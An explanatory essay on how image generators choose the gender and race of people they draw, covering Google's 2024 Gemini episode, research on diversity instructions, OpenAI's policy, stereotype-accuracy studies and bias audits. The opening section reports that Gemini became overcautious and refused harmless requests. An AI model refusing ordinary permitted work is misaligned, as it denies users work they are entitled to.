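Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings, female popes and people of colour in German Second World War uniforms. They also complained that it seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on February 22.

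Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture.

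Raghavan said Gemini had not followed this rule because Google's tuning had failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people, and because the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. The following week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable", according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini's 'unacceptable' errors and 'at scale' fixes*.

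Google kept Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the feature's return to August 28. Google restored it with a new model, Imagen 3, and offered it first to paying subscribers who used English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test prompts, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It doesn't state what share of each group Google was aiming for.

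The episode is little help in deciding how many women should appear in 100 pictures of doctors, though critics often cite it against equal shares. Real shares would have produced almost entirely white men for German soldiers of 1943, and most supporters of equal shares exempt prompts that already determine who should appear. Google's mistake was to add variety without checking whether it suited the prompt. Raghavan's rule covers when to vary the people shown but doesn't set the proportions. For "football players", for example, both real and equal shares would usually produce people of more than one ethnicity.

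### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of mistake in older generators. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, covers 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 labeled for race and 156 for gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which race or gender was most common in each group and which others took part. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

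The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of representative people from each group. They then repeated the requests with an added instruction about diversity. One version asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and another told the generator that anyone could have the role, whatever their gender or skin colour. Software labelled the faces, and the researchers compared the groups in each picture with the historical labels.

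On average, the instructions reduced factual accuracy by 11.03% and increased the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66%. Wan and colleagues define the divergence for one picture as

d = (groups shown − groups that took part) / (all possible groups)

and average it over all the pictures. The software recognises seven racial groups. DALL-E 3 scored 19% for race without any diversity instruction and about 30% with one, so its pictures contained about 1.3 racial groups too many to begin with and about 2.1 too many afterwards. Its score for gender rose from 5% to 21%. That fourfold rise from a low starting point accounts for most of the 181.66%. The gender results also need some caution, because the paper lists identical scores for both generators under one instruction, which may be a copying error.

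To measure accuracy, the researchers checked whether each of seven racial groups was correctly present in or absent from a picture. DALL-E 3 was right 64.9% of the time without an instruction and about 56.5% with one. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of the race cases in which the instruction increased diversity. It didn't fall in the rest, in some cases presumably because the original picture had left out people who really took part.

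Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds a research step before image generation. A language model identifies who took part in the event, using either its training data or Wikipedia, and adds this information to the prompt. With Wikipedia, DALL-E 3's accuracy on race rose to about 69%, higher than without any diversity instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. Even when its reasoning correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, it could still include a plan to add women.

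The test favours the Wikipedia version because the researchers used the same kind of search to find the facts for both the labels and the remedy. Newer generators also make fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts for which the company expects no demographic variation, such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o's image generator showed the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

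### Prompts that leave no room for variety

A developer who worries only about false variety may end up with a generator that shows too little variety. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators for both errors. They used 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and 40 for which they considered one of the two fixed by the meaning of a word ("actress"), a rule ("pope") or the historical record ("president of the United States").

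Adobe's Firefly was the only generator with a marked tendency to add people who didn't belong. It also showed the widest range of people for open prompts, where most of the others showed too few groups. Friedrich and colleagues then used the language model Llama 3 to choose which attributes to vary and write them into the prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The generator improved on both kinds of prompt, so reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents another debiasing method, also calls for context-aware corrections and warns that overcorrecting historical prompts can reduce users' trust in a generator.

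Someone still has to decide which prompts imply a fixed race. Friedrich and colleagues' list of such prompts includes "roman legionary" and "olympic medal winner". But Rome recruited soldiers in North Africa and Syria as well as Europe, and Olympic medallists come from all over the world. A developer who copied the list to make images more accurate would remove real variety from them.

The test also measures which groups appear, not how often. It can detect a generator that never draws a woman farmer, but it can't determine whether 30% or 50% of the farmers should be women. Reading the prompt carefully would have prevented the Black Vikings, but it doesn't provide target shares for "a farmer" or "a doctor".

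### When a request calls for facts

In *Fact-or-Fair* (2025), later published as *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues tried to separate requests that call for facts from those that call for fairness. They collected 19 US statistics on subjects such as poverty, voter turnout and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of query about each.

An objective query asks which group has the highest or lowest rate of something, so it has a correct answer. A subjective query describes a situation, such as a supermarket security guard judging which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. The prompt gives each person's name, age, gender and race. Group crime rates don't show what any of the four did, so Huang and colleagues want the model's answers to favour no group. They gave image generators simpler versions, such as a request for a portrait of someone "most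 likely to engage in shoplifting".

They measure how evenly the answers are spread with normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here k is the number of groups and each p is a group's share of the answers. H is 0 when every answer names the same group and 1 when all groups get equal shares.

Huang and colleagues then prove that accuracy limits entropy. Suppose that a share a of the answers names the correct group. The remaining 1 − a must go to the other k − 1 groups, and entropy is highest when those groups split it equally. Therefore

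H ≤ −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two options and 80% accuracy, entropy can be at most −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. With four options and the same accuracy, the limit is about 0.52. A model that is always right has an entropy of 0, and a model can reach an entropy of 1 only if it is right as often as random guessing would be, which is half the time with two options.

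"Factuality" here means naming the top group, so this does not prove that real shares and equal shares conflict. The table shows the two scores for 100 pictures of US doctors. About 61% of US doctors are men, so "man" is treated as the correct answer.

| Rule for drawing doctors | Men | Women | "Factuality" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest gender | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Real shares | 61 | 39 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
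| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The set with no women gets a perfect factuality score, although it understates women's share of the profession by 39 percentage points. The proportional set, the only one that matches the profession's actual gender split, scores 0.61. All three sets reach the highest entropy their factuality allows, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a proportional target to a parity target, or the reverse.

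The group with the highest rate of a trait may also be a minority of the people who have it. Suppose a town has 80 people in group A, 10% of whom are poor, and 20 people in group B, 20% of whom are poor. Group B has the higher poverty rate, but eight of the town's twelve poor people belong to group A. A proportional set of pictures of the town's poor would show mostly members of group A, while the "factual" answer to Huang and colleagues' query would be group B.

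Huang and colleagues' full fairness score doesn't measure parity either. It combines entropy with a comparison of a model's answers to "highest" and "lowest" queries, and a model gets a perfect score if those answers have the same distribution. A generator that drew a man every time would therefore get a perfect score. They accept this because such a generator doesn't link men or women to any particular trait, but hardly any supporter of equal shares would call it fair.

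Their distinction between asking for a fact and judging a real person still helps the case for context, since the same statistic can be useful for the first and a poor guide for the second. But the prompt "a doctor" doesn't fit either category well, because the user is doing neither.

### OpenAI's stated policy

OpenAI adopted a version of the third position in March 2025. In its addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, it reports how often the generator shows different groups, but says these figures don't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race. OpenAI wants the generator to fill in unstated details in a way that suits the context, and to show a range of possibilities instead of always drawing the most common kind of person. It concedes that the resulting defaults may not match the population of any particular region. Eventually, it wants responses to underspecified prompts to be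 more local to the user.

Users can override the defaults by naming attributes in the prompt or in their personalisation settings. The generator should follow an explicit request even if the picture is historically inaccurate. For example, it should draw a Black Viking if the user asks for one, but not if the user asks only for "a Viking".

OpenAI's way of measuring progress doesn't fit this policy very well. The generator still drew mostly men, and the company planned to make its pictures more representative by raising their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. If 7% of the orthopaedic surgeons in its pictures were women, as in the US workforce, the entropy would be about 0.37 out of a maximum of 1. Any increase in that share towards 50% would count as progress. OpenAI says it doesn't expect to reach either extreme, but doesn't say where between them it would stop.

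OpenAI's system cards from 2026 don't show whether the policy has changed. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, report how well the safeguards stop sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures. Neither gives demographic distributions or mentions localising pictures to the user. The April card links to the 2025 addendum, so the policy may still apply.

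In its "thinking" mode, the April model can search the web and make several pictures from one prompt. A system with those abilities could look up the official share of women among US surgeons and use it as the target for a set of pictures, although OpenAI doesn't say that its model does this.

### Letting users declare a target

A declared target is an openly stated target distribution for a prompt, place or user. Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target because people can reasonably disagree about which is right. The user can choose one country's statistics, worldwide statistics, equal shares or a custom mix. The system records this choice and sets the shares before it draws anyone.

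The strongest argument for involving the user is that the prompt often leaves out the context that matters. A teacher who needs real demographic shares for a lesson and a designer making a greeting card may both type "a doctor". Even a system that understood the words perfectly couldn't tell the two requests apart, but either user could explain what they need in a few words.

A record of the target also makes complaints easier to sort out. Suppose a hospital publishes a brochure in which 80% of the generated doctors are men. If the hospital had declared a target of 50%, the generator missed it, but if the hospital had declared 80%, the generator met the target and critics should direct their objections to the hospital. Nizam and Davis's system keeps such a record, so a critic with access to it could tell which had happened.

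Disclosure also makes viewers less likely to mistake equal shares for facts about the workforce, but only if the note stays with the pictures. People who copy an image from a brochure or website often don't copy the caption.

Even Nizam and Davis make some choices for the user. Arrest records could supply shares for "a person suspected of a crime", but Nizam and Davis reject them as a target because the numbers partly reflect how the police work. Their system defaults to equal shares across six skin types for that prompt. This is defensible, but it means the developers have judged which statistics should guide the pictures.

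### Defaults, wrong statistics and local prejudice

Most people who ask for a picture of a doctor will probably never set a target. They may not know the option exists or care enough to use it. Nizam and Davis leave how people would specify targets in practice to future research. Suppose a generator's default is 20% women and one user in ten changes it to 50%. If all users make the same number of pictures, women will still be only 23% of the people shown. The developer's default therefore determines most of what the public sees, and the developer must still choose between real and equal shares when setting it.

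A developer could instead make users choose a target before they generate their first picture of a person. That would reduce the influence of the default, but many users would find the question tiresome, and the order and wording of the options would influence their answers. Publishing the default is easier and would at least let people see what they are accepting.

Users who ask for real shares depend on the system to find them, and language models can get them wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave the correct gender for 95.6% of objective queries but the correct racial group for only 54.6%. Random guessing among the four racial groups would get 25%. Differences in how agencies define racial groups may explain some of the errors. Nizam and Davis also rely on GPT-4o, but ask it for complete sets of percentages, which is harder than picking one group from a list.

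Newer models that can search the web should do better, but they can't find a figure that nobody has collected. Users may also trust a wrong number more when it comes with a source and a confidence score. For common occupations, a developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping a checked table of official figures and showing users the country and year for each. The language model would then supply figures only for unusual prompts, where users have more reason to doubt them.

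Localisation may also reinforce existing stereotypes. If few women work as engineers in a user's country, a generator that follows local shares will show that user few women engineers, and people who already think engineering is unsuitable for women may take the pictures as confirmation. Supporters of real shares would still prefer accurate pictures there, but supporters of equal shares would think balanced pictures are most useful in such a country.

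The objection is stronger if "local" means what users expect to see. Suppose 30% of a region's doctors are women, but residents believe the figure is 10%. If the generator learned from which pictures residents kept or rejected, it could drift towards 10%, and the pictures would then repeat a false belief. Even people who favour real shares should oppose that. OpenAI's addendum mentions the user's location but doesn't specify whether workforce records, user feedback or something else would determine the local mix.

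A user could also declare a target in order to exclude people. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this risk, and their system can accept a target that assigns every picture to one group. This gives an individual user little new power, because anyone can already type "a white doctor". The risk matters more when an employer, a publisher or a government sets the target for pictures that other people will see. Requiring them to publish the target would make the exclusion visible but wouldn't prevent it. A developer could refuse targets that leave out a group unless the prompt gives a reason to, as "pope" does for leaving out women, but the developer would then be setting part of the target.

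## How accurate stereotypes about groups are

A generator that learned from local users' reactions could copy their mistakes about who does which job. Psychologists were slow to find out how common such mistakes are. The journalist Walter Lippmann introduced the modern idea of a stereotype in 1922, but nobody published a proper comparison of people's stereotypes with data about the groups until 1978, according to *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018).

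The accuracy of stereotypes matters for the choice of target. A picture that fits a stereotype probably misinforms people if most beliefs about groups are badly wrong. If those beliefs are roughly right, someone who objects to a "stereotypical" picture of a surgeon needs a reason other than inaccuracy.

### Comparing beliefs with facts

To test how accurate a stereotype is, researchers compare people's beliefs with a trusted measurement, called a criterion. Jussim and colleagues list three common criteria: government records, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) and self-reports from representative samples.

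Accurate beliefs can look inaccurate when they are compared with unreliable figures. In *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016) searched for UK figures to match 422 role names, such as "mathematicians" and "shoemakers". They found figures for 290, but the official categories often didn't fit the names, and they trusted only 205. For those 205, people's average beliefs about the share of women correlated with the real shares at .85. For the other 85, the correlation was only .27, presumably in large part because the figures were unreliable.

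Researchers also distinguish consensual beliefs, which are the average answers of a group of people, from personal beliefs, which are one person's answers. Suppose 30 students estimate the college graduation rates of five ethnic groups. A researcher can correlate census figures with the class averages or with each student's estimates. The averages usually correlate more strongly because one student's overestimate cancels another's underestimate.

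Researchers compare beliefs with facts in two main ways. A correlation measures whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts, and a discrepancy score measures how far each belief is from the fact. The two measures can give quite different results for the same beliefs, as this invented example shows.

| Occupation | Real share of women | Believed share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | −10 |
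| B | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| E | 90% | 100% | +10 |

If x is the real share and y the believed share, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 5,600 / √(4,000 × 8,200) ≈ 0.98

The correlation between belief and fact is nearly perfect, although the beliefs exaggerate every difference. The slope of the line that best predicts belief from fact is 5,600/4,000 = 1.4, so people believe that two occupations 10 points apart differ by about 14 points. The average error, ignoring its direction, is 12 points.

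Beliefs of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% would also have an average error of 12 points, and they would correlate perfectly with the facts (1.0). But their slope would be 0.5, because they understate the differences. To tell whether people exaggerate, one therefore needs the slope or the errors themselves, not just the correlation.

In a 1993 paper, Charles Judd and Bernadette Park separated three kinds of error that may not show up in a single score, including stereotypic inaccuracy and valence inaccuracy. Stereotypic inaccuracy means overestimating or underestimating the traits that fit a group's stereotype relative to those that don't. Suppose 60% of engineers like puzzles and 50% like dancing, but someone guesses 80% and 30%. The errors average to zero, although the person has exaggerated the stereotype. Valence inaccuracy means seeing a group as better or worse than it is, for example by overestimating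 its faults and underestimating its virtues.

Dispersion inaccuracy means misjudging how much a group's members differ from one another. Sets of pictures can have the same fault. A hundred pictures of doctors in their early fifties might come close to the profession's average age but would leave out younger and older doctors.

### What reviews of the evidence have found

Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, is the best-known advocate of the view that many stereotypes are accurate. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* (Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 2015) reviewed more than 50 studies and called stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. In studies with well-matched criteria, about 95% of the correlations for consensual beliefs about race and gender were above .50. For personal beliefs, the correlation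 was above .50 in 58% of cases for gender and only 18% for race.

They also classify beliefs by discrepancy, counting a belief as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points of the criterion, partly accurate if it is within 20, and inaccurate beyond that. In most of the studies that reported discrepancies, accurate judgements were the largest category, and errors about race and gender more often underestimated real differences than overestimated them.

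These limits are fairly generous when a group is small. Under them, three of the five beliefs in the invented example would count as accurate and none as inaccurate. One of the three is the belief that an occupation has no women when 10% of its workers are women. That error may be tolerable on a questionnaire, but a generator that used the belief as its target would never draw a woman in that job.

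Americans know quite well which positions Democrats and Republicans hold, and the correlations are high, generally above .50 for consensual beliefs. But they typically overestimate the differences between the parties by half a standard deviation or more, and strong partisans overestimate them most. Beliefs about national character were often less accurate, with correlations near zero when researchers compared them with personality tests.

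The most comprehensive review of gender stereotypes is Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's 2025 paper, *The kernel of truth in gender stereotypes*. As Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, the review covers 57 studies published between 1975 and 2021. In 673 comparisons, people correctly judged whether men or women scored higher 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between beliefs and real differences averaged .77 for consensual beliefs and .54 for individuals' beliefs. People were better at judging the direction of a difference than its size.

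People underestimated the size of gender differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, and overestimated it in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Some of the apparent overestimation in personality may come from how studies measure the real differences. Personality studies often ask people to rate themselves, and a woman rating her own assertiveness may compare herself mainly with other women. If men likewise compare themselves with other men, the measured difference will be smaller than the real one.

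Individual studies show similarly mixed errors. *Perceived Versus Meta-Analytic Effect Sizes* compared people's beliefs about gender differences with the results of meta-analyses. According to *Tears or Fears?*, a review of this research, people overestimated the differences in only two of the 17 characteristics studied, aggression and verbal ability. The review also describes university students who thought men earned better grades in subjects seen as masculine, when in fact women did.

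The accuracy score can also change when researchers take the size of a difference into account. *Of Time Gals and Mega Men* compared real and presumed differences between men's and women's preferences for video game genres. People were right about which gender liked the genre more for 16 of 17 genres. The number fell to 13 when the researchers counted very small differences as no difference.

### Beliefs about who does which job

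For image generators, the most relevant studies ask people to estimate the share of women in an occupation. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) asked 96 people in the US to make these estimates with a slider. Each person judged 30 of 60 occupations, which included surgeons, carpenters and librarians. The average estimates correlated with the actual shares at .89. For single estimates, the correlation was .64 after adjusting for the participant's gender and education. The public as a whole therefore knows very well how women and men are distributed across jobs, but one person's guess about one job can be far off.

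Gygax and colleagues also calculated the slope. Their participants had marked a scale from 0% to 100% women in steps of ten points, after instructions to estimate real proportions and not what they thought proper. For the 205 role names with good figures, the best line was

believed share = 0.242 + 0.479 × real share

On average, people estimated that women held about 29% of jobs in a role where the real share was 10%, and about 67% where it was 90%. They thus understated the difference between men's jobs and women's jobs by roughly half. The slope relating estimated to real shares rose to 0.56 when the researchers removed 51 roles that official figures listed as entirely male or entirely female, some of which were artefacts of small numbers.

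This compression can appear in the averages even if some participants judged the differences correctly. Suppose half of the participants know the real share of women in every occupation and the other half don't know and always answer 50%. Their average answers would be 30% for a real share of 10% and 70% for a real share of 90%, a slope of 0.5. Some participants may also have avoided the ends of the scale.

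An accurate belief about who does a job can lead to a more questionable belief about who is suited to it. A census can confirm that most nurses are women, for example, but not that nursing requires a feminine personality. In 1999, Mary Ann Cejka and Alice Eagly found that people considered feminine qualities more important for success in occupations with more women, and masculine qualities more important in those with more men. This fits social role theory, the idea that people infer what men and women are like from the work they see them do. *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026), from Northwestern University, applies the theory across nations.

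### How a real difference can become an exaggerated belief

People who say that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" usually mean that these beliefs exaggerate real differences between groups. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) model this process mathematically in *Stereotypes*. In their model, which uses Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of representativeness, people think first of whatever distinguishes a group from others, even if few of its members have that feature.

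Let G be the group, −G the group people compare it with, and t a type of person, such as someone aged 65 or over. The representativeness of t is the ratio

R(t) = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

In one version of the model, people weight each type's real share by this ratio raised to a power θ, and then rescale so that the shares add up to one:

believed share of t = Pr(t | G) · R(t)^θ / Σₛ Pr(s | G) · R(s)^θ

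The sum covers all types s. If θ is 0, the belief is correct. The larger θ is, the more people focus on what is distinctive.

Bordalo and colleagues use the example of Florida, which has a reputation for elderly residents. About 17% of Floridians were 65 or over in 2010, compared with about 13% of all Americans. The ratio is 17/13, or 1.31, for older people and 83/87, or 0.95, for everyone else. With θ = 1, people would think that 22% of Floridians were elderly. With θ = 5, they would think that half were. In both cases, they would correctly believe that Florida is older than the rest of the country but overestimate the difference.

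The model predicts the most misleading stereotypes when two groups are similar. The most common age bracket in Florida was 19 to 44, but the same was true of the whole country, so it doesn't distinguish Floridians. Red hair comes to mind for the Irish because it is even rarer elsewhere, though only about 10% of Irish people have it. When two groups are very different, the distinctive type is often the common one too, which is why "Swedes are blond" is a fairly good guide.

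Beliefs about a group should also change with the group it is compared to. Suppose that 39% of doctors, 90% of nurses and 15% of engineers are women. With a weak distortion of θ = 0.25, people would put the share of women doctors at about 25% when comparing doctors with nurses and about 47% when comparing them with engineers.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction by showing people a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, people's estimates for the first group shifted towards whatever had become distinctive about it. The model also helped explain which political differences Americans exaggerate most.

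Bordalo and colleagues' model, in which people inflate real differences, fits beliefs about occupations less well. It can't explain why the average beliefs collected by Gygax and colleagues had a slope of about half, unless guessing or some other influence hid the exaggeration. The model describes one way exaggeration arises, and Bordalo and colleagues accept that studies of race and gender have found accurate and understated beliefs as well as exaggerated ones.

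If the comparison group is half men and half women, the formula is identical to the one for distribution sharpening in image generators, with k = 1 + θ. This doesn't mean that stereotypes and sharpening have the same cause.

### What critics dispute

Many psychologists have given accuracy little attention because they study the harm that stereotypes do. Jussim and colleagues quote a 2008 textbook by Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor that calls stereotyping "the cognitive aspect of bias", and a book in which Rupert Brown says objective accuracy is of only marginal interest to most researchers on prejudice. This focus is reasonable, since people can also use a true belief to treat someone unfairly. But it doesn't justify claiming that stereotypes are false, and Jussim and colleagues complain that many such claims cite no study that tested accuracy.

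In the Nautilus article *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, Jussim criticised Naomi Ellemers's 2018 review of gender stereotypes for leaving out the research on accuracy. Ellemers accepted that these stereotypes contain a kernel of truth, but also stressed that expectations affect men and women. Jussim dislikes the phrase "kernel of truth" because it suggests that the true part is small. Eagly and Hall kept the phrase but asked readers in their subtitle to "consider the avocado, not the apple", presumably because an avocado's stone takes up much of the fruit.

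Another objection to the studies is that Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein call a correlation of .40 accurate, although beliefs with that correlation account for only 16% of the variation in the facts. They reply that psychologists conventionally treat .40 as a large effect, and that it corresponds to being right about 70% of the time. The 70% comes from adding half the correlation to 50%, and it applies to judgments such as "above or below average", not to estimates of a share.

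The comparison with other effects in psychology also makes stereotypes look somewhat more accurate than they are. Those effects usually measure how much one thing influences another, and even a modest influence can be important. A belief about the share of surgeons who are women, however, is supposed to match the actual share, much as a thermometer is supposed to match the temperature, and a correlation of .40 would be poor for a thermometer. This objection matters less for consensual beliefs about gender, whose correlations of .77 and .89 are high, than for individuals' beliefs, whose average correlation of .54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

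Researchers also choose which beliefs to test, and people look better informed when the real figures differ widely. Suppose people estimate the share of women in various occupations, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the real shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, as they might in a list that includes both nurses and carpenters, the correlation between estimates and real shares will be about .95. If the researcher picks occupations with similar shares, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same errors will produce a correlation of about .45.

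Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein note that little research has tested the beliefs of people in the Middle East, Asia, Africa and South America, so the findings on stereotype accuracy may not hold for many users of image generators.

Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian raised a more fundamental objection. They distinguished statistical beliefs, such as "39% of doctors are women", from generic ones, such as "ducks lay eggs", which mention no number. People accept the generic claim "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do. Bian and Cimpian argued that most stereotypes are generic and often inaccurate, or at least that generic beliefs influence people more than statistical ones do. A questionnaire that asks for percentages might miss these generic beliefs.

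Jussim responded in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He argued that Bian and Cimpian had offered no data on how many stereotypes are generic. Someone who agrees that "Alaska is cold" doesn't necessarily think that every day there is cold, so he said researchers have to ask people what they mean. He also argued that if people had only generic beliefs, their estimates of percentages should be almost unrelated to the actual percentages, but the correlations between them are high.

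That last argument shows that people have statistical knowledge, but not that they use it when they meet a surgeon or choose a picture. Someone could estimate the share of women quite well on a questionnaire and still assume that the next surgeon will be a man. Researchers would need to measure statistical and generic beliefs in the same people and see which better predicts what they do. In any case, a generic belief can't supply a target distribution, because "surgeons are men" is compatible with 60% men or 99%.

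A related complaint is that even a true average misleads when people apply it to individuals. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein answer that this confuses accuracy about a group with accuracy about its individual members. In their analogy, comparing Juneau and Boston on one January day wouldn't test whether Alaska is colder than Massachusetts. They also deny that people apply averages blindly. In the studies they review, stereotypes have an average effect of at most .10 on judgements of individuals, or .25 when people know nothing else about the person. Clearly relevant personal information has an effect of about .70.

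A small average effect can still hide large effects in particular settings. In an experiment Puddifoot describes, people called a shove violent far more often when a black person did it. But that experiment is evidence about how people judge individuals, so it doesn't cast doubt on their estimates of how many surgeons are women.

The accuracy of a belief also doesn't show why it is accurate. People may have noticed who does which job, but Gygax and colleagues point out that the media, schools and parents could shape both the beliefs and the jobs. If girls hear that mathematics is for boys, fewer may become mathematicians, and the belief that most mathematicians are men will be true partly because people held it. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), Jussim argues that such self-fulfilling effects are real but usually weak, and that expectations mostly reflect reality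 instead of creating it. Even if that is right about the effect of one teacher or employer, it doesn't show how strongly a widespread belief can affect people over a generation.

### What accuracy means for the choice of target

The research weakens one argument against a proportional target, that using real shares would only repeat a popular myth. Most people are right that men outnumber women among surgeons. But that doesn't settle what pictures should show. According to Ohio State University's *The Psychology of Gender Reconsidered*, Eagly holds that gender stereotypes are impressively accurate and also that the route to equality begins with equalising the social positions of women and men. A supporter of parity could agree that the stereotypes are accurate and still want pictures to show as many women surgeons as men.

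The findings also complicate the argument that people need to see real shares in pictures to learn who does which job. If the public already knows the broad pattern, people have less to learn from pictures, and equal shares may mislead fewer of them than the argument assumes. But people's average estimates are too close to 50% for the most unequal jobs, and equal shares would confirm these errors, which are the largest ones that accurate pictures could correct.

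A developer who chooses real shares should take them from statistics wherever reliable ones exist, because public belief would only add error. If beliefs about US orthopaedic surgeons followed the same relationship between real and estimated shares that Gygax and colleagues found for UK roles, the public's average estimate of the share of women would be about 28%, when the real figure is 7%. A generator that used this estimate as its target would show four times too many women. An estimate that was too low could remove women from the pictures altogether.

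Some roles, such as spy, have no reliable public figures on gender. Even for 422 fairly ordinary role names, Gygax and colleagues could trust the data for fewer than half. Where reliable data is missing, the average estimate from a large survey would probably be better than one developer's guess, but its accuracy would be unknown because there is nothing to check it against. A developer who used it would be matching what people believe about the role, and should label the target that way.

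## Whether image generators copy real differences or exaggerate them

Unlike people's average estimates, which make very unequal jobs look too balanced, image generators tend to make unequal jobs look even more unequal.

An auditor can test whether a generator exaggerates real differences by comparing its pictures with workforce statistics, and whether it amplifies differences in its training data by comparing them with the training pictures. Researchers often call both "amplification", but a generator can do one without the other. For example, if 39% of doctors are women but only 10% of the doctors in the training pictures are, a generator that shows women as 10% of doctors exaggerates the real gap without amplifying the one in its training data.

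### The early audits

Researchers found exaggeration soon after Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used software to match each picture to the demographic group it most resembled. Every flight attendant was matched to the female group, although women were only a slight majority in the figures they used. Nearly all the pictures of software developers showed pale, masculine faces. Luccioni and colleagues audited about 150 occupations in 2023. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises their result as pervasive male and white dominance.

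Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared the share of women in generated pictures of workers with US labour statistics. They asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" a worker and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" one, and kept 50 pictures per occupation. They had three crowd workers label each picture and used the majority label. The generated and real shares correlated at .84 for DALL-E 2 and .87 for Stable Diffusion, so both ranked the occupations roughly correctly. But DALL-E 2 came within 5 percentage points of the real share in only 8 of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in only 7.

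Chance explains some of these misses. With 50 pictures, a perfectly accurate generator would land within 5 points only about half the time for an occupation that is half women, and about three quarters of the time for one that is 10% women. Still, it should come that close for more than 20 of the 43 occupations. Stable Diffusion also erred in both directions, showing too few women among bartenders and technical writers but too many among pilots and police officers. For race, the clearest problem was that DALL-E 2 produced no images of Black people for 72% of the occupations.

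The best-known audit is Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), which used more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion pictures. The reporters made 300 pictures of faces for each of 14 occupations, according to *Stable Biases*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. In their own summary in the AI Incident Database, the reporters say that 3% of the pictured judges looked like women, compared with 34% of real US judges. They also found that 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of real US fast-food workers are White. The second comparison is looser because skin tone and race are different measures.

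### What newer generators show

In March 2025, OpenAI published figures for GPT-4o's image generator, based on prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who looked male | 86% | 79% |
| Gender entropy, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts for individuals that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
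| People in groups who looked male | 61% | 56% |
| Gender entropy, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 |

If every prompt had produced 79% men and 21% women, the entropy for individuals would have been 0.74. OpenAI measured 0.27, so many prompts must have produced nearly all men or nearly all women. In fact, 54% of the prompts gave the same gender 20 times out of 20. A generator that matched an occupation with 20% women would produce 20 images of the same gender only about 1% of the time. OpenAI doesn't compare its results with labour statistics, but unless most of its prompts describe extremely unequal jobs, this pattern suggests considerable exaggeration.

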